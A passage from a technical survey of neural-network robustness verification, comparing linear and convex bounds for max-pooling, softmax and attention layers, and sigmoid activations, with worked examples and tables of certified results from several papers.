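MaxLin's plane attains it too, as does the plane for every threshold between the two. Let s and t be the positions of x₁ and x₂ within their ranges, from 0 to 1. Between the third- and second-largest upper limits, raising λ by one unit changes the plane's height by 1 − s − t. Ti-Lin's plane is therefore lower, and so tighter, where s + t is less than 1, and MaxLin's is tighter where s + t is more than 1. The differences in height average to zero over the whole box.

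*Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes MaxLin as minimizing the highest value of the upper plane. MaxLin's plane and DeepPoly's constant both achieve this minimum, which is the largest upper limit among the inputs. MaxLin improves on DeepPoly because its plane is never above DeepPoly's constant and is usually below it.

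Ostrovsky and colleagues prove that their three planes are at least as tight as the combined rules of DeepPoly, CNN-Cert and an older verifier, Planet. In their small worked example, the upper bound on the network's output falls from 7 to 6.5. The three planes form the exact concave envelope for up to three competing inputs, but with four, the envelope can include a plane that they lack. At the point (1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4) in the example window, Ti-Lin's plane gives a tighter upper bound of 3.2, compared with 3.4 for the lowest of the three planes.

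No concave bound can be lower than 3.2 at that point. Each input is 40 per cent of the way up its range, so the point is a weighted average of corners of the input box. The corners can be chosen so that the maximum is 4 with weight 0.4, 3 with weight 0.4 and 2 with weight 0.2, which averages 3.2. The same construction works at any point and for any window, so the exact envelope needs one plane for the largest lower limit and one for each upper limit above it, except the highest. An optimizer that can keep only one upper plane needs to search only weighted averages of these planes.

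### When a ReLU comes first

Max-pooling usually follows an activation function, so Xiao, Ma and colleagues measure volume over the activation's inputs rather than the maximum's. They call a bound "block-wise tightest" if it minimizes this volume for the two operations together. They claim that MaxLin's upper plane is block-wise tightest when the activation is a ReLU bounded above by its chord.

This claim also holds, but Ti-Lin ties with MaxLin again. At the midpoint of a ReLU's input interval, the chord's height is the midpoint of the output range, so substituting the chords doesn't change the plane's height at the centre.

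Suppose the two ReLU inputs lie in [−2, 4] and [−2, 2], so their outputs lie in [0, 4] and [0, 2]. Ti-Lin's plane is x₁ + x₂ and MaxLin's is 2 + 0.5x₁. The table gives the average height of the upper bound over the ReLU inputs.

| Treatment of the ReLUs | Ti-Lin | MaxLin |
|---|---|---|
| Chord, output ranges start at 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact ReLU | 1.83 | 2.67 |
| Chord, output ranges start at −2 | 5 | 3.33 |

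In Xiao and colleagues' test on random two-by-two windows, MaxLin gave the smallest average volume, although by the formulas it should tie with Ti-Lin for ReLU. The last row suggests a possible reason. A ReLU's lower line can be z itself, and a verifier that computes the output range from this line gets a lower limit of −2, although a ReLU is never negative. This loosens both planes, but Ti-Lin's more than MaxLin's.

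Ti-Lin has the advantage in the middle row because an exact ReLU often outputs zero, which is low in its range. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* for verifiers that split ReLUs into their two linear pieces. They also propose Hybrid-Lin, which uses MaxLin's plane where the chord bounds the ReLU and Ti-Lin's plane where the ReLU's upper line is 0 or the input itself.

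### Rewriting the maximum with ReLUs

A verifier that handles only ReLU can use the identity

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

For two inputs, this loses little precision. In the first example, x₁ − x₂ lies in [−3, 1], and the ReLU's chord gives the upper plane 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.75. This plane is the average of the two sloping planes in the corner table and is also CNN-Cert's plane for this box. Its height at the centre is 2.5, the best possible. However, the chord is fixed, so an optimizer can't move from this average to either of the two planes.

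A larger window needs nested maxima. Four inputs take three ReLUs in two rounds, and nine inputs take eight ReLUs in four rounds. Each round adds a linear step and a ReLU layer, which lengthens back-substitution, and the error from each relaxation carries into the next. For the four-input window above, the best pairing compares x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄, then compares the two maxima. Even with exact ranges for those maxima, the resulting plane has height 4.17 at the centre, which is worse than DeepPoly's constant of 4 and the 3.5 of Ti-Lin and MaxLin.

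OSIP, a verifier from 2021, rewrites max-pooling in this way. In the tests by Xiao, Chen and colleagues, Ti-Lin certified up to 65 percentage points more of the inputs than OSIP and ran up to 421 times faster.

### The experiments of 2022 and 2024

In the 2022 tests of Ti-Lin, Xiao, Bai and colleagues used 13 kinds of convolutional network with max-pooling, ReLU and batch normalization, on MNIST digits, CIFAR10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 200 classes. They built all the rules into CNN-Cert's code, so that running times were comparable, and measured certified radii on ten random images per network. The largest gain over DeepPoly was 43 per cent. For the largest gain over CNN-Cert, the abstract gives 253.54 per cent and the introduction 235.54, so one of them is probably a misprint. (The paper also proposes new lines for sigmoid, tanh and arctan.)

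The 2024 tests of MaxLin changed only the max-pooling bounds and kept the activation bounds the same. The next table gives average certified radii for changes to every pixel, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Network | CNN-Cert | Ti-Lin | MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 layers | 0.01318 | 0.01837 | 0.02083 |
| Digits, 5 layers | 0.01288 | 0.01817 | 0.02712 |
| Digits, 8 layers | 0.00847 | 0.01221 | 0.01666 |
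| Digits, 3 layers, sigmoid | 0.01684 | 0.02042 | 0.02567 |
| CIFAR10, 4 layers | 0.00108 | 0.00129 | 0.00147 |
| CIFAR10, 8 layers | 0.00056 | 0.00070 | 0.00085 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 7 layers | 0.00077 | 0.00123 | 0.00128 |

MaxLin certified the largest radius on every network, with gains over Ti-Lin from 4 to 49 per cent. Its plane encloses the same volume as Ti-Lin's at each window, so volume cannot explain the difference. Running time depended little on the choice of rule, and ranged from about 10 seconds per image on the smallest digit networks to about three hours on Tiny ImageNet.

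Xiao and colleagues also compared MaxLin with DeepPoly and 3DCertify, a verifier for networks that classify objects from three-dimensional points. 3DCertify generates many candidate upper planes and picks the best. MaxLin's average radii were 14 to 62 per cent larger than DeepPoly's. They ranged from 1.4 per cent smaller than 3DCertify's, on a sigmoid network, to 40 per cent larger, and MaxLin ran up to five times faster than 3DCertify. These averages also come from small samples, ten images for all but one network.

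### Later tests

In 2025, Xiao and colleagues built Ti-Lin and MaxLin into α,β-CROWN and let it split ReLUs for up to an hour. This reversed the two methods' earlier ranking, with Ti-Lin certifying more images than MaxLin on nine of 13 networks and the same number on the other four. The table gives the percentage of images certified on some of these networks. The second column is for α,β-CROWN's own max-pooling bounds, which it tunes by gradient search.

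| Network | α,β-CROWN's own bounds | With MaxLin | With Ti-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 layers | 79.8 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Digits, 5 layers | 9.1 | 68.7 | 85.9 |
| Digits, 7 layers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR10, 4 layers | 63.6 | 74.1 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR10, 6 layers | 7.1 | 57.1 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR10, 8 layers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

This agrees with the calculation for exact ReLUs. The size of the gains is less certain. The percentages for the six-layer CIFAR10 network are multiples of one fourteenth, so the gap of 28.6 points between Ti-Lin and MaxLin may come from only four images. Many runs also timed out, including 91 per cent of those with α,β-CROWN's own bounds on the five-layer digit network, so the comparison partly measures speed.

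Results on the three-dimensional point networks are less consistent. On a 64-point network, the 2024 paper reports certified shares of 40.7 per cent for 3DCertify, 36.0 for Ti-Lin and 47.7 for MaxLin. On the 64-point network with ordinary training, the 2025 paper reports 28.1 per cent for 3DCertify and 29.7 for Ti-Lin. Different samples of objects could explain the difference.

Two other recent tests come from outside this group. In *CAPM*, Bai (2025) reports certifying 98 per cent of inputs "under certain circumstances", compared with 76 per cent for PRIMA and 73 per cent for DeepPoly. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) extends the verifier Marabou with constraints that span several neurons, which raises the number of solved queries from 156 to 245 out of 272. Those queries cover networks with max-pooling, ReLU, leaky ReLU and sign activations, so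 the totals don't measure the gain on max-pooling alone.

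## Softmax: bounded in parts, as a whole, or through the sum it feeds

Softmax is a smooth relative of max-pooling. It turns a list of scores s₁ to s_K into positive weights that sum to one,

p_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)),

and when one score is far above the others, its weight is close to 1. A robustness proof can leave out the softmax at the end of a classifier, because it never changes which class comes first. It cannot leave out the softmax inside a transformer's attention layers.

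Researchers disagree about how much of the softmax calculation to bound at once. A verifier can bound the exponentials, the sum and the division separately, or it can bound each weight as a single function of all the scores. In an attention layer, it can also skip the weights and directly bound the weighted average of values.

### Bounding the steps separately

Shi and colleagues' 2020 transformer verifier bounds softmax one operation at a time, using its rules for exponentials, reciprocals and products, so softmax requires no separate proof.

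The bounds on softmax depend heavily on how one writes the formula. Suppose two scores, s₁ and s₂, each lie between −1 and 1. Each exponential then lies between 0.368 and 2.718, so their sum lies between 0.736 and 5.437 and its reciprocal between 0.184 and 1.359. Multiplying the largest exponential by the largest reciprocal gives an upper bound of 3.69 on the first probability. Reaching that value would require s₁ to be 1 in the numerator and −1 in the denominator.

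Dividing the top and bottom by exp(s₁) removes the conflict:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)).

The difference s₂ − s₁ lies between −2 and 2, and its exponential between 0.135 and 7.389, so p₁ lies between 0.119 and 0.881, which is its true range. With more scores, the denominator contains one exponential for each difference s_j − s₁. These differences are all largest at the same corner of the box, where s₁ is at its lower limit and the other scores are at their upper limits, so the range is still exact.

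The difference form also lets a verifier run back-substitution on s₂ − s₁ directly, so whatever the two scores share cancels. If both scores equal the same input x, the difference is zero and p₁ is exactly 0.5, whereas the separate intervals would allow anything from 0.119 to 0.881. However, the verifier must bound K − 1 differences for each weight instead of K scores for the whole list.

DeepT, a transformer verifier that Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues published in 2021, uses the difference form. It also enforces the constraint that the weights sum to one, which separate bounds on the weights ignore. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* that Shi and colleagues' verifier did not use this constraint.

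The constraint that the weights sum to 1 can matter more than the bounds on each weight. Suppose the two weights each lie between 0.119 and 0.881 and average the values 10 and 11. The separate bounds alone place 10p₁ + 11p₂ between 2.50 and 18.50. Because p₁ + p₂ = 1, the expression equals 10 + p₂, which lies between 10.12 and 10.88. A verifier can use the same algebra in back-substitution by subtracting any constant from all the coefficients and adding it back at the end.

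### Where the lines lose tightness

Exact ranges do not guarantee good lines. Write d for s₂ − s₁, which lies in [−2, 2]. Wei and colleagues combine the best choices of the two earlier verifiers into one set of linear bounds, and on this interval the upper line comes out as follows:

1. The lower line for exp(d) has to stay nonnegative, so it touches the curve at −1 and equals 0.368(d + 2).
2. The sum 1 + exp(d) is then at least 1 + 0.368(d + 2), which puts its lower limit at 1 instead of the true 1.135.
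3. The chord of the reciprocal from 1 to 8.389 is 1.119 − 0.119q, where q is the sum.
4. Substituting gives p₁ ≤ 1 − 0.044(d + 2).

At d = −2 this bound is 1, which is trivial because no probability exceeds 1. At d = 2 it is 0.825, although p₁ is 0.119 there. The line lies above the constant 0.881 over more than two thirds of the interval.

The problem grows with the number of scores. Wei and colleagues sampled random lists of 16 scores, let each score vary by 1 in either direction, and measured the average gap between each bound and the true weight. For weights that tend to be small, the gap of this linear upper bound was at least ten times that of the best constant. With 128 scores, it was more than a hundred times as large. When the scores varied by only 0.2, the linear bound had a smaller average gap than the constant.

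### Curved bounds on each weight

Wei and colleagues instead keep the bounds nonlinear for as long as possible. They look for convex lower bounds and concave upper bounds, because a convex optimizer can use these directly and any tangent plane to one is a sound linear bound.

Their first pair of bounds starts from the difference form. Let q be the denominator, which is 1 plus the sum of the exponentials of the differences. Let p_min and p_max be the lower and upper limits of p₁.

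- For the lower bound, replace each exponential by its chord. This gives a linear function q̄ that is never below q, so p₁ ≥ 1/q̄. The reciprocal of a positive linear function is convex, as required.
- For the upper bound, replace the reciprocal by its chord, which gives p₁ ≤ p_max + p_min − p_max·p_min·q. Since q is convex and has a negative coefficient, the bound is concave.

The second pair starts from the logarithm of p₁, which is −log q. The function log q is a log-sum-exp, so it is convex in the scores.

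- For the upper bound, replace the exponential that turns log p₁ back into p₁ by its chord.
- For the lower bound with two scores, replace −log q by its chord and take the exponential of the result.
- For the lower bound with more scores, keep the numerator exp(s₁) as it is and replace only the exponentials in the denominator by their chords.

A variant of the last bound first subtracts the score with the largest midpoint from every score. Most exponents are then negative, where the exponential is flatter and a chord fits it better, but the intervals are wider.

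The table shows these bounds for the two-score example at d = 0, where the scores are equal and the true weight is 0.5.

| Bound on p₁ for d in [−2, 2] | Lower at d = 0 | Upper at d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Lines at every step | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Exponential and reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.324 | 0.665 |
| Exact envelopes of the sigmoid | 0.473 | 0.527 |

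The last row is available because softmax with two scores is a sigmoid of their difference, so the rules for S-shaped functions give better lines than any bound made for softmax. With more than two scores, p₁ is a sigmoid of s₁ minus the log-sum-exp of the other scores, so the log-sum-exp needs a bound too. Wei and colleagues derived a lower bound from this form, but in their tests it never beat the better of their two other log-sum-exp bounds.

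### Why the order in the table holds

Wei and colleagues prove that the log-sum-exp upper bound is never looser than the exponential-reciprocal one, for any number of scores. Both bounds are weighted averages of p_min and p_max. In the exponential-reciprocal bound, the weight on p_min is the position of q within its range, measured from 0 to 1. In the log-sum-exp bound, it is the position of log q within its own range. Because the logarithm is concave, log q is at least as far along its range as q is. The log-sum-exp bound therefore puts at least as much weight on p_min, so it is never higher.

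For lower bounds the proof covers only two scores. There the exponential-reciprocal bound is a weighted harmonic mean of p_min and p_max, and the log-sum-exp bound is a geometric mean with the same weights. A harmonic mean never exceeds the geometric mean. (The last line of the printed proof has this inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem is right.)

With more scores, the ranking of the lower bounds can change. In the random tests, the plain log-sum-exp bound was better when the largest weight averaged below about 0.8, and the variant with the subtracted score was better above about 0.9. For the upper bounds, switching from exponential-reciprocal to log-sum-exp roughly halved the average gap, whatever the number of scores.

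### From curves to planes

Wei and colleagues used the new bounds in CROWN by taking tangent planes to them at the midpoint of the score box. They trained three image classifiers with attention layers on handwritten digits and tried to certify the first 500 test images. They also tested a transformer on film reviews (SST-2), perturbing the embedding of the sentence. The table gives the percentage of inputs certified.

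| Model and perturbation | Lines at every step | Exponential and reciprocal | Log-sum-exp | Log-sum-exp, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small, 5/256 | 67.8 | 79.2 | 73.8 | 81.2 |
| Digits, medium, 5/256 | 30.0 | 62.4 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| Digits, large, 5/256 | 13.0 | 29.4 | 29.6 | 41.2 |
| Film reviews, 0.06 | 56.6 | 56.8 | 57.6 | 57.4 |
| Film reviews, 0.16 | 26.4 | 26.8 | 28.2 | 27.2 |

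The choice of softmax bound more than doubles the share of inputs certified for the two larger models on digits. It makes little difference on film reviews, where all four methods certified the same share for perturbations of 0.02 and 0.04.

Wei and colleagues believe that the older bounds do worse because replacing each step by lines accumulates error. That explanation is doubtful for the second column of figures, because step-by-step lines can also produce every tangent plane to the exponential-reciprocal bounds. The lower plane comes from using the chords of the exponentials and moving the point where the tangent touches the reciprocal. The upper plane comes from using the exact range of the sum and letting the tangents to the exponentials go below zero, which is harmless once the verifier has the range from elsewhere. In the two-score example, the tangent to the exponential at d = 0 is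 1 + d, and the chord of the reciprocal on the exact range is 1 − 0.105q. Together they give 0.790 − 0.105d, which is exactly the tangent plane to the curved bound.

The rise from 30.0 to 62.4 per cent on the medium network therefore comes from better touching points and a better range for the sum. A step-by-step verifier that tuned its touching points could have produced the same planes. Only the log-sum-exp bounds give planes that bounding softmax through the reciprocal does not.

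Wei and colleagues also used the curves directly, instead of their tangents, in a convex solver to bound how badly an ensemble of five networks could estimate its own uncertainty on a perturbed image. One measure was the average negative logarithm of the probability that the ensemble gives to the correct class, so lower is better. On unperturbed digit images the score was 0.105. For changes of up to 3/256 per pixel, they proved that it stays below 0.442 with the older linear bounds and below 0.420 with the log-sum-exp curves. Using the curves raised the time per image from 11 to 92 seconds, though with a general solver that they had not adapted to the problem.

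GaLileo (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) is a linear relaxation of softmax as a whole. Such a plane must hold over a K-dimensional box, a requirement that also makes layer normalization hard to bound jointly.

### Bounding the average instead of the weights

An attention layer uses softmax weights only through the sum c₁·p₁ + … + c_K·p_K, where the coefficients come from the values and the rest of the network. GaLileo and the bounds of Wei and colleagues fix their planes or curves before using these coefficients. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) instead computes the exact minimum of the sum over the box of scores for the given coefficients.

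Let y_j = exp(s_j), so that each y_j ranges over a positive interval. The sum becomes

(c₁y₁ + … + c_K·y_K) / (y₁ + … + y_K),

an average of the coefficients with weights y_j. Now vary one weight y_i and hold the others fixed. With A for the rest of the numerator and D for the rest of the denominator, the expression is (c_i·y_i + A)/(y_i + D), and its derivative is

(c_i·D − A)/(y_i + D)².

The numerator does not contain y_i, so the derivative never changes sign as y_i varies, and moving y_i to one of its limits never increases the value being minimized. Doing this for each score in turn leads to a corner of the box.

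A box with K scores has 2ᴷ corners, but only K − 1 of them need checking to find the minimum. Let ρ be the minimum of the softmax-weighted average of the coefficients c_j. Giving more weight to a coefficient below the average lowers the average, so at the minimum every score with c_j < ρ must be at its upper limit and every score with c_j > ρ at its lower limit. If the coefficients are sorted from smallest to largest, a minimizing corner therefore has the first m scores at their upper limits and the rest at their lower limits. Only m = 1 to K − 1 need checking, because the minimum lies strictly between the smallest and largest coefficients unless all of them are equal. A program can evaluate all these cases in one pass by keeping running totals. The maximum follows by changing the signs of the coefficients.

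### A row with three scores

In one example, three scores lie in [−1, 1] and have coefficients 0, 1 and 10. Only the ratios of the y_j matter, so we can set the lower limit of each y_j to 1 and the upper limit to e² ≈ 7.389.

| Scores at the upper limit | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| None | 11/3 = 3.667 |
| First | 11/9.389 = 1.172 |
| First and second | 17.389/15.778 = 1.102 |
| All | 11/3 = 3.667 |

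The minimum is 1.102. The second score's coefficient, 1, is not the smallest, but it is below the average, so that score belongs at its upper limit.

The other methods give lower figures for the same row.

| What the verifier uses | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Tangent planes to the log-sum-exp bounds at the midpoint | −0.171 |
| Separate ranges of the three weights | 0.697 |
| Separate ranges, and the weights sum to one | 0.783 |
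| Log-sum-exp curves, or their best tangent planes | 1.007 |
| Vertex-Softmax | 1.102 |

The midpoint tangents give the worst bound, which is negative even though the sum can't be. Moving the touching point to where the curved bound is smallest raises the result to 1.007, so for softmax too the best plane depends on what the output feeds into. Separate ranges with the sum constraint give 0.783 because they allow weights of 0.787, 0.150 and 0.063, which no three scores in the box produce together.

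Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that no sound method can do better if it knows only the coefficients and the score intervals. A sound lower bound has to hold at the corner where the minimum occurs, so it cannot exceed the minimum.

### Inside a verifier

Their verifier, Vertex-CROWN, bounds an attention layer in four steps:

1. Use CROWN to compute an interval for every score.
2. Carry the output back through the later layers to find what multiplies each softmax weight. This multiplier usually depends on the input, so replace it by a constant lower bound, which is safe because softmax weights are never negative.
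3. Solve each row of scores exactly, as above.
4. Add up the rows and the remaining terms.

Step 3 returns a number rather than a plane, so back-substitution stops there and no part of the softmax term can cancel against the rest of the network. For models with further nonlinear layers, Rezazadeh and Davoodi therefore also run plain CROWN and keep the better bound for each comparison between classes.

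The tested models are small, with one attention layer, and split each image into patches, or tokens. The full blocks in the last two rows of the table also have a shortcut connection and a small feed-forward network. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of clothing images.

| Model | Change per pixel | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Digits 0 and 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
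| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, full block | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR10 in grey, full block | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The digit rows include only correctly classified images, while the other rows include all images, so the two groups are not comparable. The Fashion-MNIST model classified 70.8 per cent of images correctly, so the result in its row cannot exceed that figure. The gain is largest on the easiest task, telling 0 from 1. With ten classes at the same perturbation, 99 per cent of correctly classified images remain unproved.

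The exact step takes almost no time. On a full block for digits, sorting and evaluating the candidates took about 0.0002 of the total 1.13 seconds per image. Nearly all the rest went to computing the intervals and coefficients that the step needs. Plain CROWN alone took 0.11 seconds.

All these comparisons are with untuned CROWN. Rezazadeh and Davoodi compare Vertex-CROWN with α-CROWN only on selected small blocks, with mixed results. With four tokens of 32 numbers each and a perturbation of 0.03, Vertex-CROWN certified 12 of 24 cases and α-CROWN 6. On a block with several attention heads and a shortcut connection, α-CROWN led by 41.0 to 33.7 per cent at 0.03 but trailed by 6.7 to 16.3 per cent at 0.05. Tuned planes seem to do better when the score intervals are narrow, and the exact solution over the box when they are wider.

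They also compared softmax bounds alone on random rows of scores, with 600 problems for each row length. GaLileo's code is not public, so they wrote their own version.

| Scores per row | Log-sum-exp | GaLileo, reimplemented | Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.8% | 16.5% | 18.0% |
| 8 | 2.3% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

No method could have beaten Vertex-Softmax here, because all three received the same score intervals and Vertex-Softmax is exact for those. If Rezazadeh and Davoodi's reimplementation of GaLileo is faithful, the more informative result is that GaLileo's planes lose so little by comparison. The reimplementation was 60 to 640 times slower, but that ratio depends even more on how well they wrote the code.

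### What a box of scores leaves out

The scores in a row depend on each other. In the earlier case where two scores both equal x, the softmax weights are constant, but the box contains corners where one score is 1 and the other is −1. Exact optimization over the box therefore gives a bound based on such a corner, which the scores can never reach.

A token's score and value also depend on each other, because an attention layer computes both from the same token. Suppose a head attends to two tokens. The first has score x and value 1 − x, with x between −0.5 and 0.5, and the second has score 0 and value 0. The output is sigmoid(x)·(1 − x), and its maximum is 0.566, at x = −0.5. A method that uses only the ranges of the weight and the value must combine the highest weight, 0.622, with the highest value, 1.5, which gives an upper bound of 0.934.

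Ordinary linear bounds do better here. Let a be the softmax weight, which lies between 0.378 and 0.622, and let v be the value 1 − x. One of the McCormick planes for their product is

a·v ≤ 1.5a + 0.378v − 0.566.

The upper line for the sigmoid starts on the curve at x = −0.5 and has a slope of at most 1/4. After substitution, the coefficient of x is at most 1.5/4 − 0.378, which is just below zero, so the bound is largest at x = −0.5, where it equals the true maximum, 0.566. A chain of inexact planes can therefore give a tighter bound than an exact solution over a box, provided that the planes keep x as a variable. This is why it makes sense to take the better of the two bounds.

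Rezazadeh and Davoodi measured how much each approximation loosens the bound on tiny attention models where a dense grid of inputs gives the answer almost exactly. With a single row of scores, the remaining gap was 0.205, of which 0.157 came from replacing the values by constants and 0.048 from treating the scores as independent. With two rows and a shortcut connection, treating the scores as independent loosened the bound by 0.228, and minimizing each row separately, as if each could have its own worst input, loosened it by another 0.151.

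### Conic certification of an attention head

A method has to represent scores and values together to recover the link between them. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, does this for one attention head at a time. He argues that the main difficulty in attention comes from the scores, which multiply a query by a key, rather than from softmax. If a query and a key both vary over boxes, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens.

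When the query is fixed, however, the worst case is easy to compute. The output is a weighted average of values, and asking whether it can reach a level λ is the same as asking whether

the sum of exp(s_j)·(v_j − λ) over all tokens

can reach zero. Each term now depends on one token only, so a program can maximize the terms separately and then search for the λ at which the total is exactly zero. In the example above, the first term is largest at x = −0.5, and the equation 0.607(1.5 − λ) − λ = 0 gives λ = 0.566, the true maximum.

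For a varying query, Ataei solves a convex relaxation:

1. List the perturbations of all tokens and all softmax weights in one vector, and introduce a matrix with one entry for every product of two items on the list.
2. Write the scores and the output as linear functions of the list and the matrix. The matrix already contains the products of queries with keys and of weights with values.
3. Require the matrix, bordered by the list itself, to have no negative eigenvalue. Every real input satisfies this, and it prevents the products from straying too far from the items they multiply.
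4. Write each softmax weight as the exponential of its logarithm. Keep the lower side of this relation exactly, which convex solvers can do with a constraint called an exponential cone, and replace the upper side by a chord.
5. Maximize the output.

He proves that the error shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius. The output changes in proportion to the radius, so the error becomes negligible relative to that change as the radius shrinks. No method that uses only score intervals and value ranges can guarantee this. On a family of two-token heads like the example, where the score rises as the value falls, the error of such methods stays proportional to the radius, while the relaxation returned the true maximum to within the solver's precision.

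Ataei then tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five short texts, perturbing the normalized tokens that each head takes as input. The perturbation radius is a fraction of the length of each token's vector. The next table gives the median error of the upper bound as a percentage of how far the output can actually move. CROWN and α-CROWN used auto_LiRPA's default softmax bounds, which are those of Wei and colleagues.

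| Query | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.002 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.39 |
| Fixed | 0.01 | 11.3 | 9.0 | 2.2 |
| Varying | 0.002 | 18.6 | 15.9 | 1.9 |
| Varying | 0.01 | 217 | 172 | 9.8 |

The conic bound was tighter in all 5,760 cases. With a fixed query, the errors of CROWN and α-CROWN also shrank roughly with the square of the radius, so the conic bound was tighter by a constant factor of about four. Nobody has proved that their errors must shrink this way. With a varying query, the conic bound's advantage over CROWN grew from a factor of about 8 at a radius of 0.001 to 22 at 0.01. Running α-CROWN for up to 500 steps changed the typical ratio by less than 0.1 per cent, so the remaining looseness does not come from poorly tuned lines.

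Ataei's explanation applies to any method that bounds one operation at a time. Such a method adds up the worst case of every operation, even if no single input reaches them all. For example, in the variance of a layer normalization, if the perturbation has length at most r, any single centred feature can move by almost r, but they can't all do so at once. For the 768 features of GPT-2 small, adding the separate worst cases overstates the squared term by a factor of 767. This doesn't mean that whole certificates are loose by such factors, because the argument concerns only the curved part of a function, and the linear part usually dominates for small perturbations.

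The conic bound is slow to compute. CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case and α-CROWN less than a second, while the conic relaxation for five tokens took a median of 10 seconds with a fixed query and 22 with a varying one. With a varying query, the median rose to 115 seconds for nine tokens and 382 for 13. The matrix grows with every token, so this form is impractical for texts of ordinary length. Ataei describes a version with many small matrices whose size grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, but he has not measured how much tightness it loses. His certificates also cover only the output of one head for perturbations at that head's own input. Verifying the whole network would still require propagating the bounds through the later layers.

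## Whether a smaller enclosed area gives a stronger certificate

For products and max-pooling, planes that enclose the same volume can give very different bounds on a network's output, so volume alone isn't enough to choose between them. S-shaped functions allow a more direct test because the published rules for them enclose clearly different areas. If area is a good criterion, the rule with the smaller area should certify more.

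### A network where the closer lines fail

Zhang, Wu and colleagues, whose verifier is called NeWise, give a small sigmoid network as a counterexample. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between −1 and 1, and the task is to prove that the output y is positive. The lines and ranges they publish fit the function

y = 7σ(z₁) − σ(z₂), where z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂.

Both neurons have the input interval [−2, 2]. VeriNet's rule gives each of them the lines with the least area, 0.527 + 0.204z above and 0.472 + 0.204z below. With these lines the output range is [−0.079, 6.073], so the proof fails. NeWise instead uses the tangents at the two ends of the interval. They enclose more than six times the area, but the output range is [0.177, 5.817] and the proof succeeds. (Without rounding along the way, the two lower limits are −0.075 and 0.164.)

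A lower bound on y uses the lower line for the first neuron and the upper line for the second. With either pair of lines, the resulting expression increases with both x₁ and x₂, so the worst input is x₁ = x₂ = −1, where z₁ = −2 and z₂ = 0. The bound therefore depends only on the height of the lower line at −2 and the height of the upper line at 0.

| Lines | Loss at z₁ = −2, times 7 | Loss at z₂ = 0 | Lower bound on y |
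|---|---|---|---|
| Least area for both neurons | 0.382 | 0.027 | −0.075 |
| Tangents at the ends for both | 0 | 0.171 | 0.164 |
| Tangents at the ends for the first, least area for the second | 0 | 0.027 | 0.307 |
| True minimum | – | – | 0.334 |

The tangent at −2 is exact at that point, while VeriNet's line is 0.055 too low, and the weight of 7 multiplies that error. VeriNet's line is the lowest possible in the middle of the interval. The best combination therefore takes one neuron's lines from each rule. Zhang, Wu and colleagues' gradient search gave the same range as this combination, [0.307, 5.693].

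Which rule does better depends on the weights. If the 7 is replaced by a weight w of at least 1, VeriNet's lines lose 0.055w + 0.027, while the tangents at the ends lose 0.171 whatever w is, so VeriNet's lines are better when w is below about 2.6.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *DualApp*, describe a network on which VeriNet's lines do better overall. Its first layer appears to be the same, and the ranges they give imply that the next two neurons receive 3σ(z₁) + σ(z₂) and 2σ(z₁) − σ(z₂). For the first of these, the tangents at the ends give the narrower range, [0.687, 3.313] compared with [0.666, 3.334]. For the second, VeriNet's lines do, with [−0.398, 1.398] compared with [−0.432, 1.432]. Neither rule is best even for two neurons in the same layer. (The paper prints [0.694, 3.292] for VeriNet's lines on the first neuron, which seems to be an error, because those lines cannot give so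 narrow a range.)

### Twenty sigmoid networks

Zhang, Wu and colleagues also compared average certified radii on 20 sigmoid networks, using 100 images for each. VeriNet's rule gave the larger radius on 13 networks and DeepCert's on 7. No difference exceeded 3 per cent. If the two rules were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in four.

This is a weak test of area because the two rules enclose almost the same area. Comparing NeWise's own lines with VeriNet's is a stronger test. On [−2, 3], for example, NeWise's lines enclose more than four times as much area. On the same 20 networks, NeWise certified larger average radii than VeriNet on all 11 convolutional networks, by 0.6 to 35 per cent, and smaller ones on all nine fully connected networks, by 7 to 12 per cent. Choosing the lines that enclose less area would therefore have given the smaller average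 radius on more than half of the networks.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are more likely to be monotonic because the neurons in a layer share their weights. This is probably not the full explanation, because in Wu and colleagues' later tests on ten convolutional networks with tanh or arctan, NeWise's radii were 17 to 20 per cent below VeriNet's. Xiao, Bai and colleagues, who developed Ti-Lin, propose that the sigmoid itself is responsible. They think that because its outputs are never negative, the trained weights are more likely to be non-negative too. Counting the positive and negative weights in the tested networks would check this directly.

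### A definition for the whole network

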